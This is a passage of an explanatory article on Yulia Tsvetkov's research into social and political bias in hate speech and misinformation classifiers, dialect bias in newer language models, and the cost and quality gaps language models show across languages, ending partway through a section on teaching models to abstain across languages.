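# Yulia Tsvetkov on political and social bias and multilingual safety in language models

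## Tsvetkov's research and the detection of subtle social bias

Yulia Tsvetkov is an associate professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language. Her group, TsvetShop, aims to extend language technology "beyond individual populations and across language boundaries", according to her university staff page. Its publications cover topics from machine translation to mental health stigma, and include a 2023 study of political bias in language models that won a best paper award at ACL, a leading conference in the field.

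Tsvetkov grew up in Ukraine and then Israel, where she studied at the Technion, worked in industry for a couple of years and took a master's degree at the University of Haifa. She wrote her doctorate on multilingual NLP at Carnegie Mellon University. In an interview with the linguist Chris Potts (Stanford's *Podcast episode*, 2022), she credits an 11-month postdoc at Stanford with changing her direction. She went there to learn something new, took up computational social science (the study of social questions through large bodies of data), and then moved on to gender bias and the ethics of computing. She joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 2017. According to *NLP for all*, a 2022 University of Washington profile, she moved to that university in July 2021.

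### Basic concepts

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict words. This first, general training is called pretraining. Developers often follow it with fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on labelled examples of one task. To build a hate speech filter, for instance, they might fine-tune a pretrained model on thousands of tweets that people, called annotators, have marked as hateful or harmless. The filter is a classifier, a system that sorts text into categories. Filtering hate speech is the downstream task, the practical job they use the model for.

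Social bias is a systematic difference in how a text or system portrays or treats social groups. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021), which Tsvetkov wrote with Anjalie Field, Su Lin Blodgett and Zeerak Waseem, finds racial bias in data, labels, models, model outputs, and researchers' social analyses of those outputs. Labels matter a great deal in hate speech detection because a classifier learns to reproduce its annotators' judgments.

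### What is wrong with a yes-or-no label

Researchers usually build hate speech datasets by collecting posts and paying workers on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark each one as hateful or not. Tsvetkov told Stanford that this approach has a great many problems. Toxicity is a matter of degree, and hate speech is only its extreme, so a binary label misses condescension, objectification and other milder forms. Workers also label the sentence alone, although its harm depends on "who says what to whom," as she put it. A sentence that looks clearly hateful can be benign between friends. Her group's favourite example of the reverse is "Linux time," which is innocent almost anywhere but breaks the norms of a forum devoted to Microsoft.

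Annotators bring their own biases, and so do the researchers who write the definitions. There is good evidence of bias among annotators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues that measured annotators' racist beliefs. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to judge anti-Black remarks harmless and were more likely to see toxicity in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

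Tsvetkov's last objection is that platforms delete the worst posts, so researchers train models on what moderators left behind, and nobody knows how well that represents the abuse people actually post. People who plan their abuse also use code words and odd spellings to get past filters.

She did not claim to have a clean remedy. Annotators who knew more about the speakers would judge better, but giving them that knowledge threatens the speakers' privacy. A definition narrow enough for one community might allow objective labels, but the resulting tool would be of little use elsewhere. Annotators can grade posts on a finer scale, but a platform still has to either take a post down or leave it up. The criticism is most useful as a guide to which errors to look for, and two earlier papers from her group each tried to address one of them.

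### Disagreement as a signal

A microaggression is a remark that subtly, and often unconsciously, expresses prejudice against a member of a marginalised group. "For a female, you've got backbone" is an example. Filters built to detect slurs miss such remarks, which can read as compliments. In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019) ran examples through the Perspective API, a Google tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1, and got scores between 0.07 and 0.27.

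The team, which included Tsvetkov, started with 2,934 incidents that people had reported to the website microaggressions.com, including 1,314 about gender and 1,278 about race. Three annotators who knew the research sorted a sample into four themes, such as attributing a stereotype to someone or denying a person's experience. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These reports make poor training data for a detector because people remember some incidents and forget others, and they reword what they heard. Random social media posts are also poor training data because microaggressions are rare in them and untrained workers cannot reliably identify them.

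So the researchers asked annotators an easier question, which was how offensive a post is. They reasoned that almost everyone agrees about a friendly remark or an open insult, while men and women will often differ over a remark that slights women. If that is right, the researchers can look for microaggressions by seeing who disagrees, and nobody has to decide whether a post is one.

Each worker saw a Reddit post, imagined having written it, clicked to reveal a reply, and rated how offensive the reply was on a seven-point scale. Workers also stated their gender. The first batch held 1,007 random posts from 28 forums where gender often comes up, 59 gender-based remarks from the website, and 57 controls, each clearly harmless or clearly offensive. For every post, the researchers compared men's average rating with that of women and non-binary workers. They then trained a classifier to predict,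 from the words alone, which posts would show a gap of at least 0.25, with women and non-binary workers more offended. A second classifier predicted offensiveness alone. The researchers used both classifiers to choose 2,000 new posts for workers to rate, and themselves read the 120 with the highest discrepancy scores.

The results supported the basic idea. Remarks from the website divided the genders significantly more than openly offensive posts did. Of the 120 selected posts, 13 (10.8 percent) were microaggressions, compared with 6 of 200 random posts (3 percent). The rate was more than three times as high among the selected posts, but the counts were small, and about nine in ten of the selected posts were not microaggressions.

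The discrepancy classifier did no better than the offensiveness classifier, supplying 6 of the 13 finds to the other's 7. Breitfeller and colleagues suggest this was because some remarks in the website data had offended men more than women, while the discrepancy classifier had learned to detect only the reverse. The final selection used discrepancy scores for posts from both classifiers, so the similar results are evidence against predicting disagreement from the text, but much weaker evidence against using disagreement itself as a signal.

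Tsvetkov told Stanford in 2022 that disagreement was the paper's central idea and that the typology had distracted from it. Later work on race gives the idea some support. In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Black participants picked up subtle stereotypes and implied intent that other participants often missed. Averaging such ratings into one label loses that information.

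### Training against a dialect adversary

Annotators also make the opposite mistake and see abuse where there is none. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect, so part of the fault lay in the labelling. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Thomas Davidson, Debasmita Bhattacharya and Ingmar Weber found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. The bias usually shrank but persisted when they compared only tweets that shared a suspicious keyword.

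Relabelling everything is slow and expensive. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) instead tried to train a fairer classifier on the flawed labels. In their system, an encoder H turns a tweet x into a list of numbers, a classifier C uses those numbers to predict the toxicity label y, and an adversary D uses them to predict whether the tweet is in African American English.

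Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder and classifier learn to predict toxicity in the ordinary way, and the encoder picks up dialect along with everything else that helps. In the second, the researchers alternate. They train the adversary to predict dialect from the encoder's numbers, and then adjust the encoder and classifier to make this quantity small:

α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

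L measures how far a prediction lies from its target. The first term rewards correct toxicity labels. The second is smallest when the adversary outputs 0.5, which means it can no longer predict the dialect from the encoder's output. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers chose 0.05, so this phase of training focuses almost entirely on hiding dialect.

They trained one version on 100,000 labelled tweets and another on 25,000. No dataset had labels for both toxicity and dialect, so they used an existing statistical model to label dialect, and counted a tweet as African American English when the model gave it a probability of at least 80 percent. They also tested the systems on 20,000 tweets from a corpus associated with African American users, assuming that none was toxic. The table gives the false positive rate, the percentage of harmless tweets in African American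 English that each system flagged as toxic.

| Training set | Test tweets | Flagged as offensive: ordinary → adversarial | Flagged as hateful: ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same dataset | 20.94 → 17.69 | 3.23 → 2.60 |
| 100,000 tweets | Dialect corpus | 16.44 → 14.29 | 5.03 → 4.52 |
| 25,000 tweets | Same dataset | 38.27 → 42.59 | 0.70 → 2.06 |
| 25,000 tweets | Dialect corpus | 23.68 → 24.34 | 0.28 → 0.83 |

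With the larger training set, the method helped modestly and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.2 to 80.3 percent. With the smaller set, it made every rate worse. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had marked 97 percent of the African American English tweets in that test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to measure on, so the rise from 38 to 43 percent is a difference of about two tweets. But the small sample cannot explain why the rates also rose on the dialect corpus, which is large. A more likely reason is that a system can hardly unlearn dialect and still recognize toxicity when dialect and the toxic label coincide almost perfectly, which would mean the method works worst when the labels are most biased.

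Even when the method worked, the encoder kept some trace of dialect, and trying to remove more of it made hate speech detection collapse. The paper defines fairness as equal false positive rates across groups but reports those rates only for African American English, so the results do not show how much the gap with other tweets narrowed.

### Case notes in child protection

In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) studied text where the stakes are far higher than with tweets. They used 3.1 million notes that caseworkers in one anonymous US county wrote about families between about 2010 and 2020. Tsvetkov was the senior member of the team. Agencies were already looking for software to mine such notes, and the team tested the kinds they might buy, comparing results for Black and white families.

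The county already used a tool that scores each referral from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The researchers rebuilt it with 818 facts from county records, then added the 1,000 words from past notes that best predicted whether a child would be removed. Adding the text barely changed the model's accuracy. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the model flagged as high-risk fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Field and colleagues conclude that the text did not worsen racial disparity overall, and that the loss of privacy and transparency are greater concerns in risk scoring.

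The reassuring overall result is too simple for families with a history in the system, because most children in the test had no earlier notes. Among the 4,133 cases that did, adding text raised the false positive rate (children flagged but never removed) from 32 to 40 percent, and the gap in that rate between Black and white children grew from 2.7 to 6.2 percentage points. The model also missed fewer of the children whom authorities later removed, and this improvement was larger for Black children. Having any notes raised a child's score, whether or not the child was later removed.

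The clearest bias was in name recognition software, a seemingly harmless tool that picks out people mentioned in a text. A caseworker might use it to find a relative who could take in a child at short notice. The team searched the notes for names already in county records and measured how many each of four programs found. All four found a smaller share of Black clients' names than of white clients'. In case notes, the widely used program SpaCy found 72.8 percent of white clients' first names and 61.5 percent of Black clients'. For the best program, the gap was under two percentage points. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Ruby".

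Results were inconclusive for a third kind of software, which works out whether "she" and "the mother" are the same person. Only 200 notes had the necessary annotations, and the main test used 80 of them. No difference between Black and white families was statistically significant, but with so small a sample this is weak evidence either way. The team could not test ChatGPT or similar products because that would have meant sending confidential notes to an outside company. The records also give race as a caseworker perceived it, and removal from home, the outcome that the risk model predicts, may itself reflect bias.

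### The same bias in newer models

These results describe an earlier generation of software. General-purpose language models now do much of the moderation and annotation, so the concern about who labels the data applies to them too. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 short texts, each in both standard American English and African American English with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models rated the African American English versions as less professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. Eighteen rated them as more toxic, by an average of 9 points.

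The toxicity result most closely matches the work of 2019 and 2020, but it is by far the smaller of the two effects. Ratings of "professional tone" partly reflect what employers conventionally expect, although Törnberg rightly notes that nothing in the dialect's grammar makes it unprofessional. In his experiment with names, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. But all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by 31 points on average. He suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors look for but not the less visible one. That explanation fits the results, but he did not test it.

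His set-up may have enlarged the gaps, since the models were given texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that models attach more stereotypes to African American English when they are shown both versions together. Fine-tuning reduced the bias for some traits when the models judged tweets singly, but the gains did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparison. There is therefore still no dependable fix, six years after the adversarial method. Choosing a model from another country does not help either. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports negative associations with the dialect in at least nine of ten models, from several world regions, when the models judged a prospective neighbour or roommate.

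Much of Tsvetkov's 2022 criticism still applies to moderation tools. Google is retiring the Perspective API, and platforms are replacing it with language models that read a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group, which the text alone does not reveal. Agreement between the systems and the community ranged from slightly below chance to weak, and was worst for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media.

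Several of the models in that audit, including GPT-4o, are well behind the best of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better. Adding instructions doesn't clearly fix the problem. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, some systems improved and others got worse, and the explanations mostly repeated the wording of the definitions. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, after the researchers added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, but its scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones.

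## How political leanings pass from training text into classifiers

Many errors in hate speech filters begin with the people who label the data. A filter can also pick up bias earlier, while the underlying language model is learning from unlabelled news and forum posts. Tsvetkov and three colleagues traced political bias from this text through to classifiers in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), the study that won the ACL award. They asked whether ordinary political text gives a language model a political leaning, and whether a classifier built on that model then treats social groups or news outlets differently.

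### Placing a model on the political compass

The researchers used the political compass test, an online questionnaire designed for people. It has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

Some of the models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, could not write a reply because they are encoder models, which learn by predicting hidden words in a sentence. The researchers gave these models each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten most probable words for the gap. They then added up the probabilities of those on a positive list ("agree", "support", "endorse") and those on a negative list ("disagree", "oppose", "deny"). They recorded the answer as agreement or disagreement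 according to which total was larger, and as strong if the totals differed by more than 0.3.

To use invented probabilities, a model given the statement "The freer the market, the freer the people" might assign 0.52 to "agree" and 0.08 to "support", for a positive total of 0.60, and 0.20 to "disagree". The other seven words are on neither list and don't count. Rescaling the totals to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The difference is 0.50, so the researchers would record "strongly agree", which moves the economic score to the right. If the totals were 0.45 and 0.35, the difference after rescaling would be only 0.125, and they would record "agree".

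Models that generate text, such as GPT-2, wrote open-ended replies to each statement. A separate stance classifier judged whether each reply agreed or disagreed with the statement. The researchers generated ten replies per statement, dropped those the stance classifier was less than 90 percent confident about, and averaged the rest. As a check, three annotators read 110 replies. They found a clear position in 80 of them, and the stance classifier got 97 percent of those right.

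The 14 models fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. BERT and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that the older models learned more from books and the newer ones from more liberal web text, or that training on human feedback shifted the newer ones. This comparison can't show the cause, because the models also differ in size and design. The researchers had to keep the model fixed and change the training text to find out how the text affects political leaning.

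### Changing the training text

The researchers further pretrained RoBERTa and GPT-2, which means they continued the models' general training on chosen bodies of text, or corpora. They used six corpora: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit posts. Each Reddit corpus held about 800,000 to 950,000 posts. Before training, the researchers removed any text that a hate speech classifier flagged, because they wanted to study the effect of respectable text.

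Left-leaning text generally moved the models left or in a liberal direction, and right-leaning text did the opposite. The most striking case was RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit, when its social score went from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. RoBERTa's average change on the social scale was 1.60 with Reddit and 0.64 with news, while on the economic scale it was 0.61 with Reddit and 0.90 with news. An average of 1.60 is hard to reconcile with a six-point move in one of three Reddit corpora, unless movements in opposite directions partly cancel out. The authors guess that people on forums argue about social issues while newspapers write more about the economy.

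The researchers also split each corpus at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later halves. Most models were further from the centre when trained on the later text, which the researchers attribute to growing polarization. But the later Reddit corpora were also bigger. The left-leaning one had about 238,000 posts from before that date and 558,000 from after it.

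The amount of partisan text alone may not matter much, judging by another experiment by Feng and colleagues. They worried that someone might build an extreme partisan model, so they tried to build one themselves by training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for longer. But the economic score stayed near the centre, and the social score moved without approaching 10 or −10. They treat this as a preliminary result that doesn't rule out other ways of building such a model, and they declined to release the partisan models.

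Later work supports the link between text and leaning in models that nobody had deliberately trained toward a political side. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the positions that training documents take on policy issues with the positions of models trained on them. The average correlation is 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. It is already high before fine-tuning and rises little afterwards. For one version of the open model OLMo 3, it goes from 0.91 to 0.96, each time measured against the data for that phase of training. These figures rest on a modest number of policy issues, so the margins of error are wide (0.59 to 0.98 for the 0.91 figure). A correlation can't show that the text caused the leaning. The 2023 experiment is better evidence of cause because the researchers changed the training text themselves.

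### What happens to the classifiers

To build classifiers for hate speech and misinformation, Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left- or right-leaning text. Everything else, including the labelled examples, was the same for all five models. For hate speech they used two collections of posts sorted by the group under attack, with about 160,000 and about 277,000 posts. For misinformation they used about 30,000 items from a fact-checking dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class, so that a common class does not dominate the score. The last row shows results for a combination of partisan models.

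| Model | Hate speech, smaller set | Hate speech, larger set | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |
| Partisan ensemble | 90.21 | 91.84 | 90.88 |

On hate speech, less than one point separates the best and worst partisan models. The gaps are larger on misinformation, where the model trained on left-leaning text beat its right-leaning counterpart by 2.1 points when the text came from news and by 1.8 points when it came from Reddit. No single partisan model improved on the original by more than a few hundredths of a point, so further pretraining on political text was mostly useless or harmful for these tasks. The researchers left the centrist and non-political corpora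 out of this comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the political content and how much from any extra training on news or Reddit.

The authors care more about the breakdown by group. In their summary, left-leaning models do better on hate speech against minorities, such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and right-leaning models do better on hate speech against dominant groups, such as men and white people. These are some of the scores behind it:

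| Target of the posts | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

The results support the half of the claim about minorities fairly well. Both left-leaning models outperform both right-leaning ones on posts about Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latino people and about women, though by at most about two points. The exception is posts about Jews, where the right-leaning news model slightly outperforms the left-leaning Reddit model.

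The evidence for the half about dominant groups is much weaker. The right-leaning Reddit model is the best of the four on posts about white people but the worst on posts about men, by almost two points. On average, the left-leaning models do slightly better on posts about men. On posts about white people, the right-leaning news model beats the left-leaning news model by 0.13 points, which could easily be noise. The paper gives no margins of error for these per-group scores, and even the overall scores, which rest on far more posts, vary by 0.2 to 0.7.

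A model can also score better on posts about a group while catching less of the abuse aimed at it. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues report recall, the share of hateful posts that a model flags, and precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. On posts about Black people, the right-leaning Reddit model has the highest recall of the four, at 87.4 percent, against 84.7 percent for the left-leaning news model. It scores worse overall because it raises more false alarms, with a precision of 76.4 percent against 82.4. On posts about white people, the left-leaning Reddit model has the highest recall and the lowest precision. So the political text changed how readily each model flags posts about a given group, and these numbers don't fit the simple explanation that a model overlooks abuse of people its sources dislike.

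For misinformation, Feng and colleagues report that left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and that right-leaning models did the opposite. In one example, both left-leaning models failed to flag a false item quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices, while both right-leaning models flagged it. The pattern is plausible, but some of the samples look very small. The left-leaning news model scored 96.30 percent on the conservative *National Review*, which would match 26 correct answers out of 27.

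### Does political diversity help?

If differently trained models make different mistakes, combining them might cancel some out. Feng and colleagues tested this with a partisan ensemble, which pools the predictions of models with different leanings. On misinformation it reached a balanced accuracy of 90.88, compared with 88.61 for the best single partisan model. It also beat the original RoBERTa on all three datasets, by 1.5 to 2.1 points. These gains are larger than most of the left-right differences in the study.

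Combining classifiers usually improves accuracy whatever their political leanings, so the ensemble's gain may not come from its range of political perspectives, as the authors believe it does. If three classifiers are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. Real classifiers share many mistakes, so they gain less, but they generally gain something. The obvious control is an ensemble of the same size made of several copies of the original RoBERTa, each fine-tuned from a different random starting point, or of several models with the same leaning. The paper compares the ensemble only with single models, so it shows that pooling these models works but not whether their political differences contributed.

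*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington and New York University, extends the idea to chatbots. They fine-tuned six small language models on the six corpora from the 2023 study, so that each would represent a community, and connected them to a large model such as ChatGPT. The small models comment on the user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarize all of them to give a range of views. It can pick the comment that best fits a perspective the user asked for. Or it can answer once for each comment, and the system then averages the answers, weighted by each community's share of the population.

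One test measured how often the system picked the most common survey answer among a given group of Americans. ChatGPT scored 53.1 percent alone and 56.4 percent with the small models. Across models, the improvement over the best alternative was largest for groups defined by political party, as one would expect if the political content of the corpora mattered. This result makes the system somewhat better evidence for diversity than the 2023 ensemble. Developers can also add a model for a neglected community without retraining the large one.

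### Can a questionnaire measure a model's politics?

The compass scores are the most disputed part of the 2023 study. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 papers that had applied the test to language models. Ten of the papers used prompts meant to force the model to choose one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues removed those prompts, four of the ten models they tested gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. Most of the invalid replies set out arguments for both sides. They argue that if a model takes sides only when forced to, the side it takes is poor evidence of its values.

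This objection largely doesn't apply to the study by Feng and colleagues, who let the generating models reply freely, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. It still partly applies because the confidence filter exists to remove replies that take no clear side, and human annotators found 30 of these among the 110 replies they checked. A model that is usually neutral would therefore get its score from the few replies in which it took a side. The encoder models had even less room for neutrality, since the researchers counted only words for and against.

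Röttger and colleagues also found that small changes in wording greatly affected the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when they asked how it "perceives" each statement, and −3.2 and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. That difference is larger than the one the test's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, although the model stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. Feng and colleagues had also tried several paraphrases and called the results "moderately stable", with a version of GPT-3 giving the most consistent answers.

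The effect of wording matters more for small shifts than for large ones. Rewording moved scores by up to about 2.5 points in the two models that Röttger and colleagues examined. That is much less than RoBERTa's six-point shift after training on left-leaning Reddit text, but much more than the average shifts after training on news, which were under one point. Feng and colleagues used the same method before and after training, so wording alone can't have produced the shifts, though different wording might have made them larger or smaller.

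The most far-reaching objection is that people don't give chatbots questionnaires. When Röttger and colleagues asked for more natural responses, such as blog posts, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 19 of the 62 statements, and the open model Mistral did so with 23. They recommend testing models in the setting that matters and limiting claims to that setting. By that standard, the hate speech and misinformation experiments are the soundest part of the 2023 study, because they measure performance on practical tasks and don't depend on the compass.

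Feng and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the test as "far from perfect", with an unclear scoring system, vague statements, a possible libertarian bias and a focus on Western debates. Two numbers also don't show when someone is liberal on one issue and conservative on another. They add that they work in the United States and that their own politics may have affected how they interpreted the results. They argue in defence that the method would work with any questionnaire, and that another, the 8 values test, gave similar findings.

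Researchers still use the compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent yardstick for comparing many models, and cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different tests. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) addresses the instability by averaging over it, testing eight open models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other conditions. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the conditions had a large influence on the scores. The study also revisits how leanings affect classifiers, by telling models to adopt political roles. The roles changed performance on downstream tasks, but the effects depended on the task and dataset and did not follow simply from the role's quadrant of the compass. This fits the uneven results for men and white people in 2023.

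### Current chatbots

Recent studies mostly ask chatbots political questions directly. According to *PoliticsBench* (2026), Westwood and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly all of 24 models leaned significantly left. They measured this by how slanted the answers seemed to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put questions from that research to six newer models, and a reporter judged whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that most leaned left, including two with a conservative reputation. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya (from the right-wing site Gab),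 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Elon Musk's Grok 4.3, and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides. The models had only 30 words per answer, which leaves little room for a second view. Anthropic objected that people don't use Claude this way, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The word limit can't fully explain the results, though, since Gemini gave both sides in the same space.

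A much larger Swedish study got a different result. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues from Sweden's election campaign, in tasks ranging from analyses to social media posts. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT, the most one-sided model in the American test, mostly wrote neutral texts, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. These writing tasks are closer to what Röttger and colleagues recommend than 30-word answers are. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since the middle of Swedish politics could well count as left in the United States.

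Tests that force a model to choose still produce the most dramatic numbers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test by the research studio Convovo, which told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The models also searched the web before answering, and a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39 percent of Grok's answers, so some of the slant may have come from search results rather than training text.

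## How language models serve and protect speakers of different languages

Tsvetkov, who trained in multilingual NLP, criticizes researchers for testing systems in many languages and then reporting the average. She told Stanford that the average hides the gap between languages with huge amounts of digital text, such as English, where accuracy is very high, and the many languages without good tools. Large language models do best in the first group because they need so much data, and those languages are mostly spoken by communities that are already privileged. She wants researchers to measure fairness across languages as well as accuracy. She said they would then see that a couple of thousand languages in Africa alone have no tools.

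Suppose one system answers 60 percent of questions correctly in each of two languages, while another gets 90 percent right in one and 30 percent in the other. Both average 60 percent, but the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 for the first system and 0.25 for the second. A system that is equally bad in every language also gets 0, so the coefficient is only useful alongside accuracy.

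Speakers of different dialects of the same language can also get unequal service. TsvetShop lists two 2024 papers on this, a benchmark called DialectBench and a study of regional dialects of Yoruba, a West African language. In both, systems handled the standard variety better than the others.

### The price of a sentence

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Tokenization, the process of splitting text into tokens, usually starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the sequences that appear most often in a training collection. A common English word ends up as a single token, while a word from a language that is rare in the collection stays split into several tokens.

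Some scripts also need more bytes per character. A Latin letter usually takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a character in an Indian script even more. In *MAGNET*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024) give the example "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to Luna." It takes 43 bytes in English and 148 in Telugu, a language of southern India.

Ahia, Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on ChatGPT in an earlier paper, *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023). Tsvetkov co-authored both studies. The researchers ran translations of the same sentences through ChatGPT's tokenizer and counted the tokens. Languages in Latin script needed the fewest, while some languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many.

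Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens and a shop uses the model on 10,000 customer messages. At 200 tokens each, the messages use 2 million tokens in English and cost $10. If Telugu needs five times as many tokens, the same messages cost $50 in Telugu. In the researchers' tests on summarizing news, Telugu and Amharic cost up to four times as much as English.

Tsvetkov had told Stanford a year earlier that writing systems probably matter less than where research funding comes from. The 2023 results suggest that script matters a good deal for cost. Latin-script languages with little data often cost less to process than languages in other scripts with more data. The researchers also trained new tokenizers on matching amounts of text in each script, and the gap remained.

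Token counts also limit how much text a model can process at once. ChatGPT's limit at the time was 4,096 tokens. In most languages it did better when the prompt included worked examples, but most of the Telugu and Amharic news articles took up so many tokens that not even one example would fit.

Ahia and colleagues conclude that people in less developed countries pay more for worse results. They have good evidence on price, since in all three tasks they analysed, cost was higher for languages from countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The evidence on quality is mixed, because results for those languages were worse in fact-checking but scored higher in news summarization. The higher scores don't show better service, as automatic scores for summaries are hard to compare between languages. All these figures are for a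 2023 tokenizer, and the gap may be different for current models.

Charging by the character would be one alternative, though languages also differ in how many characters they need. *MAGNET* changes the tokenization itself. The model reads raw bytes, and a small network called a boundary predictor estimates whether a segment should end after each byte. Earlier systems of this kind used a single predictor and a single target length for all languages. *MAGNET* has a separate predictor for each script and sets its target from the average number of bytes in a word, which is about 5 in English, 10 in Russian and 20 in Telugu. At those targets, 100 bytes of English and 400 bytes of Telugu both come to about 20 segments.

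The researchers trained models on nine languages and found that the largest token savings and the best accuracy came from different settings. At the strongest compression, the Indian languages needed nearly five times fewer tokens than with ordinary tokenizers but lost about 5 percent in performance on average. On one question-answering test, the average score across languages was 41.1 with word-length segments and 44.6 with the gentlest compression, matching the score of a model that read every byte separately. A company would have to build its model this way from the start, because the boundary predictors are trained together with the rest of the model.

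### Knowing when not to answer

Research on "multilingual safety" covers two reasons for a model to decline a question. Abstention means declining because the answer is likely to be wrong, as a model should when asked for the date of a medieval treaty it has little information about. Refusal means declining because the answer could cause harm. A model should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour, even if it could answer accurately.

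Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, deal only with abstention. Tsvetkov is the senior author. Their method has three steps:

1. The model proposes an answer to the question.
2. The same model writes three paragraphs of feedback on whether that answer is correct, each in a different language related to the language of the question.
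3. The model reads the feedback and judges the answer true or false. If it judges the answer false, it abstains.

The idea is that a model may have learned different facts and perspectives in different languages, so feedback in several of them can expose a mistake. The researchers chose the languages by combining six kinds of similarity, including grammar, sound and geography.

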